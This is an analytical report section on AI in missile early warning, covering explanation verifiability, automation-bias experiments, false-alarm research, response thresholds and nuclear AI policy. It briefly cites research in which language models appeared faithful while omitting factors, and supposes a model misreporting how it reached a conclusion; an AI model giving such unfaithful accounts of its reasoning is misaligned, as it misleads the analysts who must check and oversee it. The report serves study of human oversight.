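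The check can still miss an omission. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research in which models appeared faithful but left out important factors. A stated reason that passes the check correctly describes what influenced the model, but the alert can still be wrong. For example, the heat and the track could both have influenced an alert about a weather rocket.

### How explanations affect people's decisions

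Explanations might still help if they led people to accept good advice and reject bad. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 people recruited online. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person, and paid bonuses that nobody could earn in full by copying it. Some participants received only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also received an explanation, which was either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

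On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. With the AI's recommendation and confidence, people reached 89 per cent. Adding an explanation gave 88 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. The other two tasks also showed no significant gain from explanations. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects offset each other in the average.

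Book reviews were an exception, where an explanation improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggested that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help and so learned to rely on it less. They also tried showing the arguments for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

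The extra trust would have different results in a warning centre, because most alerts are false. Suppose an explanation makes people accept five more recommendations in every 100, whether right or wrong. If they see 1,000 reviews and the AI is right 84 per cent of the time, they accept 42 more correct recommendations and 8 more wrong ones. If they see 1,000 alerts and 1.8 per cent are true, as in the earlier example of a quiet year, they accept about one more true alert and 49 more false ones.

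Newer experiments with language models have had similar results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which explanations again increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself. In a separate trial with 400 people, researchers tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighted uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced over-reliance in some conditions, but people generally got no better at telling good advice from bad, and some became more confident after choosing badly.

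### Explanations that a person can verify

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, proposed that these results occur because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. In their example, a user who is told only that a maze has a way out must trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the user can check in seconds whether it crosses a wall.

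They sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation made verification possible.

| Could people verify the answer from the explanation? | Results | Person and AI together did better than either alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3, but showing the AI's confidence worked as well |

The pattern is striking, but the results were already known when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification. They also counted a trivia experiment among the five successes, although an earlier paper they co-wrote with Bansal and colleagues had listed it among those where the team did no better than the AI. Without it, four successes out of four would still support the idea, though on few cases.

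Checking the AI's path through the maze can confirm that there is a way out, but it can't rule one out. If the path fails, the AI's explanation is wrong, but another path may work. Similarly, an analyst who opens the image behind an alert and finds a forest fire has refuted that piece of evidence, but there may still have been a launch elsewhere.

Fok and Weld also argue that for a single decision, a verifiable explanation matters more than a faithful one. A language model might misreport how it reached its conclusion and still give the coordinates of a launcher that has left its shelter, which an analyst can check against the image. She can verify that the launcher has moved, but she still has to judge why. The model's conclusion can be wrong even when its observation is true, because no image shows what a government will do tomorrow.

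### American standards for analysis

The US rules for intelligence analysis already require much of what a verifiable explanation would contain. Intelligence Community Directive 203, first signed in 2007, grew out of a law Congress passed after the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Four of its nine standards for analytic tradecraft bear directly on alerts. They require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and judgements, and consider alternatives.

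In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, US government intelligence analyst McMahon (2024) described what a generative AI tool would have to do to meet two of these standards. To separate information from judgement, the tool would have to cite original documents, mark exact quotations and report facts before characterising them. In McMahon's example, a surveillance report describes a driver who goes through red lights and the wrong way down a one-way street. The tool should list those actions and only then suggest, with a source, that the driver was trying to escape surveillance. To consider alternatives, it would have to offer another plausible explanation and identify that explanation's weakness.

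For the missile base, an explanation of this kind would give the temperature of the vehicle park tonight and on comparable nights, with a link to the measurements. It would present "possible launch preparations" separately as a judgement, beside an alternative such as a routine convoy. A Shapley credit of 0.45 meets neither requirement, because it doesn't describe the quality of the source or any other cause of the heat.

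McMahon recommended new wording for the directive to require analysts using generative AI to rely on their own judgement and be able to explain their reasoning and evidence. An analyst who can only repeat an alert could not comply. But the wording would cover analysts' assessments, not data that machine learning had already processed, and McMahon acknowledged that analysts may not know when data has been processed this way. An analyst could therefore receive an infrared track that a model had filtered without any explanation of the filtering.

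The paper also recommends the explainability principles of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which call for explanations that users can understand and that correctly reflect how the system produced its output. Faithfulness is therefore a requirement in itself. Fok and Weld's priority is more useful for a decision within minutes, while faithfulness matters more to the engineers and auditors who decide beforehand whether to use the model.

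Users can also settle some questions before any alert. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), an essay that was not peer reviewed, recommends that analysts learn what a tool can answer, whether its training data resemble the present case, and whether its output is a description, a prediction or a claim about causes. It also warns that people cannot always compare a model's results with their own, because they cannot do some of the analyses themselves. Training would help an analyst recognise that problem but would not give her the missing evidence.

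### British work on trust and uncertainty

Britain's Dstl found that analysts compare an AI's answer with answers from other sources, and learn about the system as they do so. If the system does not show how it got its answer, they trust it less and work more slowly. Dstl's guide accepts that AI can shorten a decision from weeks to minutes, but says people then spend some of the time saved working out why the AI gave its answer. Some analysts compared the work to babysitting "a narrow-minded genius". These findings come from interviews and observation, and the guide does not estimate how much time is lost.

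Hughes, Carter and colleagues held interviews and focus groups with 30 participants for *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a CETaS report for the British government. They then gave 16 senior officials invented results from a machine-learning system in an exercise about election security. The officials were uneasy about results that nobody could interpret and wanted support from other intelligence. They trusted AI more to identify an event than to identify its cause. In their view, an AI result could start an investigation but did not justify high-stakes action by itself.

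The officials' knowledge of AI varied so much that technical details helped some and shut others out of the discussion. Hughes and colleagues therefore recommended a plain assessment with further details on request. They also suggested reducing the technical measures to the model's accuracy and its past consistency, then combining these into one "statistical confidence" rating.

A single rating is convenient for a minister but leaves out information that an analyst needs. An accurate model with an erratic record could receive the same rating as a less accurate but steady one. Hughes and colleagues expected analysts to keep the detailed measures, which addresses part of this problem. Their study did not cover tactical decisions, and they recognised that checking AI results by hand could use up the time the AI saved. Officials could ask for a technical annex before a meeting on election security,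 but they would not have time to do so while a missile was in flight.

### An explanation an analyst can check in a minute

In the earlier example of a missile with a ten-minute flight, the commander had 120 seconds. An analyst might get 60 of those seconds to check the alert. The table lists what an explanation could contain and how long each check might take. The times are invented and would apply only if everything opened on one screen.

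| Content of the explanation | What the analyst does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The observation in one sentence, separate from the judgement | Reads what the sensor detected, where and when | 5 s |
| A pointer to the raw sensor data, with the same place on an ordinary day | Looks for a hot spot that moves like a missile | 20 s |
| The state of each sensor and any software they share | Finds out whether a second, separate sensor supports the alert | 15 s |
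| The likeliest innocent cause and the data that would reveal it | Checks the Sun's position or a list of announced launches | 15 s |
| The record of similar alerts | Reads how many were true | 5 s |

The pointer should lead to data from before the model processed them, not to a cleaned-up image. Designers would also have to keep the explanation short. A list of 200 credits might explain more, but nobody could check it in a minute.

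Nobody seems to have published a test of such a display with warning crews. A test could follow the design of Bansal and colleagues. Crews would get the same recordings with either the alert and its confidence alone or the full display, and would have 60 seconds to decide. Researchers would then count how many true alerts the crews accepted and how many false ones they rejected. False alarms would need to outnumber true alerts by a realistic margin.

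Analysts cannot check some alerts against the raw data, because they lack the clearance to open the data or cannot perceive the pattern in them. The most useful explanation for such an alert would name an independent sensor that could confirm or refute it and give the time when the sensor should be able to do so. For a distant launch, it would name the radar and the time at which the missile should rise above the radar's horizon, so that the analyst knows when the lack of a detection begins to count against the alert.

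## How people act on machine alerts under time pressure

Even with a good explanation and a second sensor to consult, an analyst has to accept or reject the alert, and under time pressure she can err in either direction. Psychologists use the term automation bias for accepting a false alert because a machine raised it, despite other evidence that should have raised doubt. An analyst may also reject a true alert because she prefers her own judgement to a more reliable machine's output, which is called algorithm aversion.

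Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, point out that automation bias can also lead people to do nothing, because they expect the machine to alert them when something is wrong. As an example of algorithm aversion, they cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The Patriot crews of 2003 made the opposite mistake by accepting a wrong classification.

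Reducing one error often increases the other. Suppose a system raises 1,000 alerts and 18 are true, the same share as in the earlier quiet-year example. The table compares four invented crews.

| Crew | True alerts accepted | False alerts accepted | Share of accepted alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every alert | 18 | 982 | 1.8% |
| Trusting (accepts 95% of true alerts, 20% of false ones) | 17 | 196 | 8% |
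| Sceptical (accepts 60% of true alerts, 2% of false ones) | 11 | 20 | 35% |
| Rejects every alert | 0 | 0 | – |

The sceptical crew passes on a tenth as many false alarms as the trusting crew, but it dismisses seven real attacks. An experiment on warning has to measure both kinds of error, because even the crew that rejects everything is right 98.2 per cent of the time.

### An aircraft test in nine countries

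Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports one of the largest experiments on automation bias in a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the wing's taper and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. They practised five times without a time limit, then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

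After most answers, participants received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether its advice was right. Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice.

Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people more willing to follow it. Among those who received AI advice, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for people in the middle, and 16 per cent for those with the most. People who had failed every practice round of the task changed their answers on AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

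In the harder rounds, people changed their answers in response to AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often. Time pressure may have contributed, but the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last. The time limit applied to identifying the aircraft, so people may have felt less pressure when they later decided whether to accept the advice. To isolate the effect of time, researchers would have to show the same images with different time limits and also limit the time for that later decision.

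Changing an answer was sometimes reasonable. Participants were right in an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds, or 53 per cent, when guessing would have given 50 per cent. Someone who is almost guessing has good reason to follow an adviser said to be extensively tested. The experiment is therefore better evidence of when people rely on advice than of when they rely on it too much.

### West Point cadets

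Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

When the AI was wrong, cadets changed to its answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. These estimates are adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap. Cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent of cases) than when it was still in testing (4.6 per cent), while the public's rates were almost the same.

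The cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about uses of AI but less likely to believe that it is more accurate than people. This is probably a good combination for a warning crew. But Kahn and colleagues could not show that military training produced it, because the academy selects its students, fewer than half of the cadets they contacted took part, and the public had taken the test three years earlier, before chatbots were common.

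The results on algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but their totals look too large for that. The advice was right half the time and there were only two possible answers, so it should have contradicted participants in only about half of the trials with advice. The 702 members of the public each had five easier rounds, about four in nine of them with AI advice, which makes roughly 1,560 trials with advice in total, but they count 1,592.

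The 45 per cent therefore probably includes many people who already had the right answer and sensibly kept it. This problem does not undermine the cadets' better record with wrong advice. The cadets scored 77 per cent in practice, compared with 52 per cent for the public, so wrong advice probably contradicted them more often and gave them more chances to make the error.

The experiment could not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no alert, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. This gap is serious for missile warning because a filter might remove a real track from the screen.

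There is less evidence on senior officers. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. In a conjoint experiment, they judged invented AI systems whose features varied at random. The officers trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise, stayed under some human control or was subject to international oversight. Lushenko interprets this as evidence against the view that soldiers defer uncritically to machines. But he measured stated trust, and officers may act differently on a real alert. A warning system is not itself lethal, so officers might trust it more readily than a weapon, even if its alert leads to the use of one.

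### When people improve on the machine

A person who checks a machine's answers can make the final result worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared people working with AI against people alone and AI alone, using a measure called Hedges' g. In simplified form, it is

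g = (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

A positive g means people with AI did better than the comparison. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| People with AI compared with | g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when the task was to choose between fixed options | −0.27 |
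| The better of the two, when people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the last two rows. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent. Together they reached 69 per cent, four points below the AI alone. In identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong.

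For missile warning, this suggests that a crew should not second-guess software on tasks the software does better, such as picking a faint moving source out of thousands of pixels. A crew is more likely to help when it has information the software lacks, such as an announced rocket launch or a sensor under repair. But the evidence for dividing the work this way is limited, because only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance.

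Results also differed greatly between experiments, which the averages do not show. The analysis included only experiments that measured how well people and AI each did alone, so it leaves out tasks that neither can do without the other.

### The Wisconsin field study

People greatly improved on a model's alerts in a field study of farm waste in Wisconsin. In February and March 2023, researchers used the model to search satellite images for manure on snow-covered fields, from which it can wash into rivers. Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection*, report that the model reduced 40,995 images to 533 detections for the state's environmental agency. Staff at the agency's central office checked these on screen and discarded the ones that looked wrong. Regional specialists investigated the remaining 123 by visiting fields and contacting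 farmers, and confirmed manure in 64 cases.

Screening by the staff raised the share of confirmed detections from 12 per cent (64 of 533) to 52 per cent (64 of 123). If every discarded detection was false, the staff removed 410 of the model's 469 errors, or 87 per cent. Before screening, about 35 per cent of detections with a score above 0.8 were real, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of those between 0.5 and 0.6. After screening, specialists confirmed low-scoring detections as often as high-scoring ones, because the staff had added information that the model's score lacked. Summer pictures of the same fields were especially useful because they showed when a dark patch was a clump of trees or a building.

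Nobody knows how many real cases the staff discarded, because Rothbacher and colleagues assumed that all the discarded detections were false. An environmental group running its own trial at the same time sent volunteers to 24 detections that the agency had also received but not followed up, and they found manure at eight. If a third of all 410 discarded detections were real, the agency missed about 137 cases, more than twice as many as it confirmed. That estimate is probably too high, because the group chose the highest-scoring detections near its volunteers, and it is based on a small sample. The two organisations also confirmed similar shares of detections with the same score, which would be unlikely if the agency had discarded many real ones.

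Missile-warning crews lack most of the conditions that helped in Wisconsin. A barn is easy to recognise in a photograph, whereas a distant launch may occupy only a few pixels. The staff in Wisconsin could compare pictures from different seasons, and the manure was often still there the next day. The environmental group made 90 per cent of its visits within a day of receiving a detection, and the slowest took four days. A missile crew has minutes and cannot send anyone to look. Field visits also settled most of the cases investigated, so the staff could learn from their mistakes. If they discarded a true detection, the only consequence was that one farm escaped a warning or a penalty.

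The Wisconsin method is a better model for warnings that come days ahead, such as Raven Sentry's. For missile warning, the closest equivalent is to put useful background, such as a map of gas flares, on the crew's screen before an alert arrives.

### Repeated false alarms

People may stop responding to a warning system that is usually wrong. Tornado warnings in the United States are a good test of this, because there are many of them and about 75 per cent are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the country with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12 to 29 per cent more people and injure 14 to 32 per cent more, other things being equal.

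The tornado study measured deaths and injuries, which matter more than what people say they would do, but it did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, such as weaker housing, and a statistical model can adjust only for the differences its designers include.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no evidence that false alarms made people less likely to take shelter, based on four surveys with a total of 4,162 participants in the south-eastern United States. The actual false-alarm ratio in a county did not predict whether residents took shelter. Residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their estimates of the false-alarm ratio were unrelated to the real one. Those who believed false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. However, people's reports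 of their own behaviour may be inaccurate, and other survey research has found that people in counties with more false alarms do respond less, so the question remains open.

Tornado forecasters have accepted more missed tornadoes and shorter notice in return for fewer false alarms. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, one specialist said that forecasters had adopted "a higher threshold for warning" and that their skill had not changed. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit, because people are more likely to die when a tornado strikes a place with many false alarms.

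More warning time does not always help. Black and Ashley (2011) describe earlier research in which warnings up to about 15 minutes ahead reduced tornado casualties, while longer warnings were associated with more deaths than no warning. One suggested reason is that people who wait and see no tornado conclude that the warning was false. A missile-warning crew could make the same mistake. If a satellite detects a distant launch and the radar shows nothing for ten minutes, the crew may begin to dismiss the alert even though the missile is still below the radar's horizon.

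Household responses to warnings are only a limited guide to how warning crews behave. A family can choose whether to go to the basement, but a crew has orders to examine every alert. Crews also know their system's record much better than residents know the local false-alarm ratio. Repeated false alarms are therefore more likely to make a crew examine alerts less carefully than to make it ignore them completely.

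### Workload and the cost of a miss

The Space Force's 6,500 possible missile events a month come to about nine an hour, which leaves less than seven minutes for each if they are evenly spread. In practice, several may arrive together. A crew short of time has to rely on quick signs, so it can accept a false alert because the software scored it highly, or dismiss a true one because it resembles earlier false alerts.

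A filter that removed 80 per cent of the events would leave about two an hour, giving the crew half an hour to examine each. But a more accurate system may also make the crew less watchful, and so less inclined to use that time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

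The harm a missed attack would do pushes people towards accepting alerts, especially when they would be among the victims. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was heading for its own battery. The prospect of blame also pushes people towards inaction. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame a harmful action more than a harmful failure to act, even when the results are the same.

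These pressures probably affect people differently at each stage of a warning. An officer who reports alerts risks far more by suppressing a true one than by passing on a doubtful one. A leader who must decide whether to fire has much more reason to hesitate. Petrov's decision in 1983 was unusual partly because he was at the reporting stage and still called the alert false.

### Reactions to automated nuclear threats

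Some experiments on nuclear automation measure how people respond to a threat rather than how they judge an alert. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In two versions of the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. In one, he keeps control of the launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detect such an attack.

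Participants estimated the chance that Russia would carry out the threat and the chance that it would launch by mistake. They also said whether Britain should use missiles or aircraft anyway. The table shows how answers differed between the automated version and the other version.

| Participants | Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy the threat | Russia would launch by mistake |
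|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12 points more likely | Lower | 13 points more likely |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | More likely | No clear difference | More likely |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No clear difference | About 9 points lower | No clear difference |

The MPs were more willing to back down from the automated threat even though they did not think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

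None of the 117 MPs surveyed saw an alert or had to decide whether one was true. Someone with excellent judgement may back down from an automated threat simply because they fear a machine that cannot be reasoned with. The question about accidents was the closest to the subject of warning, but it asked for an opinion of another country's system. Schwartz and Horowitz think the MPs may have trusted a government to test such a system properly. The survey could also have missed a modest difference because the sample was small.

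### What volunteers can show about warning crews

Horowitz and Kahn argued that volunteers from the public could reasonably stand in for the junior military personnel who would identify aircraft. Their own later test casts doubt on this, because cadets did much better in practice than the volunteers and followed wrong advice less than half as often. Missile-warning crews train far longer on their own equipment than the cadets did on pictures of aircraft, so the volunteers' error rates probably do not apply to those crews.

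Training does not guarantee less automation bias. The Patriot crews had trained too, partly in ways that encouraged them to trust the software. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the type of participant made no significant difference to whether people and AI did better together. This gives some support for relying on experiments with volunteers, but the analysis may have missed a real difference, and the participants it gives as examples are doctors, students and people recruited online.

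Half of the advice in the aircraft test was right, while most alerts a warning crew sees are false. A crew that has dismissed a thousand false alerts may treat the next one differently from volunteers who have just seen five right answers and five wrong ones. Volunteers also work alone and lose nothing if they make a mistake, whereas a crew has checklists, colleagues and a telephone line to other command centres.

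Researchers can still use volunteers to find out which conditions make an error more or less likely. To measure how often crews make that error, they would have to test crews in the crews' own simulators, with mostly false alerts and a realistic time limit. They would need about 175 independent false alerts per group to distinguish reliably between crews that accept 8 per cent of false alerts and crews that accept 18 per cent. That is feasible during ordinary training, but the crews would know they were in an exercise. The alerts would seem completely real only if they were fed unannounced into a live display, as happened by accident at NORAD in November 1979.

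## Procedures and laws that decide what an alert may trigger

A crew that accepts an alert has many possible responses short of firing a weapon, such as pointing another sensor at the suspected missile, starting aircraft engines or notifying other commands. A false alert does little harm if it only moves a radar, but it could start a war if it leads to a missile launch. Governments therefore need a different standard of proof for each response, and they have to set those standards in advance because there is no time to do so during an alert.

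In *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Dennis Phua suggests how to grade responses. When China held exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, Taiwan could detect the ships and aircraft, but governments could not be sure whether China was sending a political signal or preparing for war. AI can speed up detection much more than this kind of judgement. Leaders may still take precautions, because these often require less confidence than a conclusion about the other side's intent.

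If an alert triggers a precaution, the opponent may mistake the precaution for preparation to attack and take precautions of its own. Analysts may then count that reaction as further evidence for the alert, although their own side caused it.

Phua wants leaders to ask four questions before they act on an AI-enabled warning. Can others see the response? Can leaders reverse it if later information changes the assessment? Does it create commitments that are hard to undo? Does it narrow their options before they understand what is happening?

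### How sure leaders should be before each response

Let F be the harm a response does after a false alert, and B the harm it prevents if the attack is real. By the same comparison of costs used earlier to set a threshold, acting makes sense when the probability of an attack is higher than

F / (F + B)

The table uses invented values of F and, for simplicity, sets B at 1,000 for every response.

| Response | Can others see it? | Can leaders reverse it? | F | Minimum probability of attack |
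|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point another sensor | Usually not | Yes, in seconds | 1 | 0.1% |
| Start bombers' engines | Sometimes | Yes, in minutes | 10 | 1% |
| Fire an interceptor into empty airspace | Yes | No | 50 | 5% |
| Send troops to a border | Yes | Slowly | 250 | 20% |
| Strike an enemy's missiles before launch | Yes | No | 9,000 | 90% |
| Launch nuclear missiles before impact | Yes | No | 99,000 | 99% |

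A single-sensor alert in the earlier quiet year had a 1.8 per cent chance of being true. That probability would be high enough to justify pointing a sensor or starting engines, but not any of the other responses.

Troop movements raise all four of Phua's questions. The other side can see them, and a government that has sent soldiers to protect an ally may find it hard to withdraw them. But troops usually move in response to warnings of an attack days away, so officials have time to check the evidence first. Even talks with allies can convince an opponent that a coalition is forming against it, and a public statement leaves less room for diplomacy.

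Firing an interceptor is irreversible, but a battery can reasonably do it on fairly weak evidence if nothing else is in the sky. If the target might be a friendly aircraft, as it was over Kuwait in 2003, F could rise to 1,000 and the minimum probability for firing to 50 per cent.

Some planned missile defences would leave no time for a person to check an alert. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports what Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, told the Senate about Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. He said it would have an autonomous element and hoped that an interceptor in space could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. If sensors needed 60 seconds to detect the missile, as in the earlier example, 30 seconds would remain for everything else, including the interceptor's flight.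 The system could destroy a space rocket or a test missile if it misclassified the launch. People would have to control such a weapon mainly by deciding beforehand when to switch it on and which launch sites it covers.

A strike on missiles before launch needs much stronger evidence, because it would be an act of war against a country that has not yet attacked. The New Republic reports that Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million US Air Force contract, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78 per cent, were accurate. The figure does not show how many of the predictions concerned attacks. If 78 per cent of its launch warnings were right and a government acted on all of them, more than one strike in five would hit a country that was not about to launch. Rhombus officials say the company also helped calm a crisis between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at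 Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for nuclear preparations.

Nuclear retaliation before impact has the highest standard in the table, a 99 per cent chance that the alert is true. Even the best joint alert in the earlier examples falls short, at 95 per cent. The 99 per cent standard depends on how much a country gains by firing before the attack lands instead of afterwards.

### Whether faster warning gives people more time

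Supporters of faster warning argue that it gives leaders longer to think. Agahi expects AI to help officials by bringing together information that analysts might not process quickly enough in a crisis. Phua accepts that faster warning can strengthen deterrence and that delay is sometimes too dangerous, but he also expects faster warning to shorten the time states have to test an interpretation before they act. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command, raises the same concern about "shortened action and response windows".

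How the procedure sets the deadline partly determines which effect occurs. In the earlier example of a missile with a ten-minute flight, the assessed alert reached the commander 360 seconds after launch, or 305 seconds with faster software. Carrying out a response took 120 seconds, so the commander had to decide by 480 seconds.

| Rule for the commander | Decision due with slow software | Decision due with fast software | Time to decide with fast software |
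|---|---|---|---|
| Decide within 120 seconds of the alert | 480 s after launch | 425 s after launch | 120 s |
| Decide by the last useful moment | 480 s after launch | 480 s after launch | 175 s |

The software is the same under both rules, but only the rule that keeps the deadline fixed gives the commander extra time to check the alert.

The public evidence suggests that armed forces often use the time saved to act sooner. The reported gain in the Army's Project Convergence trial was a faster shot. In its revised targeting doctrine, the Pentagon also expects AI to "increase the tempo of operations", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Both examples concern targeting, where a slow decision may let the target escape. A nuclear commander has more reason to wait, but may also fear that the opponent has sped up its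 own decisions.

### Measures that help people check an alert

The table pairs several obstacles to checking an alert, identified in earlier sections, with practical measures against them. The times are invented and match the earlier example of a one-minute check.

| Measure | Obstacle it addresses | Time needed during an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Show an independent sensor outside the fused score | One fault may affect all the evidence in the score | 15 s, once the sensor can detect the missile |
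| Label content produced by AI and list its sources | Readers may assume that a person has weighed the evidence | 5 s |
| Give the analyst access to raw data | The display shows only processed results | 20 s, or 5 minutes if a colleague has to open the data |
| Rehearse false alarms | Crews may get little practice at rejecting a convincing alert | None |
| Agree limits on automatic action | A person may have no time to intervene | None |

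Reading the sensor, the label and the raw data takes 40 seconds in total, which fits within the analyst's minute if everything is ready.

The independent sensor is probably the most valuable measure, because in the earlier calculation independent confirmation raised the share of true alerts more than better filtering did. Keeping a radar's result out of the fused score lets the crew check whether it agrees with the satellite's. The main drawback is that the crew must wait for a distant missile to rise above the radar's horizon.

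A label disclosing the use of AI would have told readers of the 2026 report about a Chinese ship that the report's central claim came from a chatbot. But readers may stop noticing labels once most reports carry one, so the label should identify which claims AI produced and link each to its source, much as Intelligence Community Directive 203 already requires analysts to describe their sources.

Access to raw data fits within the minute only if someone on duty already has clearance to open them.

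Rehearsals take no time during an alert, but they have to include both false alarms and real attacks, because a crew that practises only on false alarms may learn to reject every alert. Managers should run them on equipment with no connection to the live display, to avoid another false alarm like NORAD's in November 1979.

Limits on automatic action are most useful for responses that leaders can reverse. For example, software could start bombers' engines after a single infrared alert. The order would lapse after 15 minutes unless a radar detected the missile or an officer renewed the order. Fifteen minutes is long enough for a forward radar to detect the intercontinental missile in the earlier example. The limits would also forbid automatic take-off. An enemy that learned the limits could try to stay within them, so a government might publish the general rule and keep the exact times secret.

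### What governments have promised about nuclear weapons

China and the United States affirmed on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement covers the final decision but not the warning that leads to it. France and the United Kingdom have made a broader commitment to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". A UN General Assembly resolution quotes both commitments.

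A missile-warning crew informs a nuclear decision, so the French and British wording would presumably cover its work. The United States used very similar language in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The Biden administration repeated it in 2024 in a framework that accompanied National Security Memorandum 25, a presidential order on AI.

President Trump rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), does not mention nuclear weapons. The rescission removed one public text that protected the human role in warning but did not by itself change nuclear procedures. The new memorandum calls for a classified annex, which could contain a similar rule.

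In section 1638 of its defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress welcomed AI as a way to strengthen the security of early warning networks and made it US policy that AI should not compromise "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. AGORA reproduces the section in *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, describes it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning while leaving final authorisation to people. The section does not require anyone to verify an alert.

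In 2026 Congress was considering a stricter law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. As of 17 November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass the final defence bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

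UN resolution 80/23 is broader but does not bind governments. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of command, control and communications systems for nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not start a nuclear decision by themselves. The introduction mentions automation bias and misleading outputs, but the operative paragraphs include no procedure for checking a warning.

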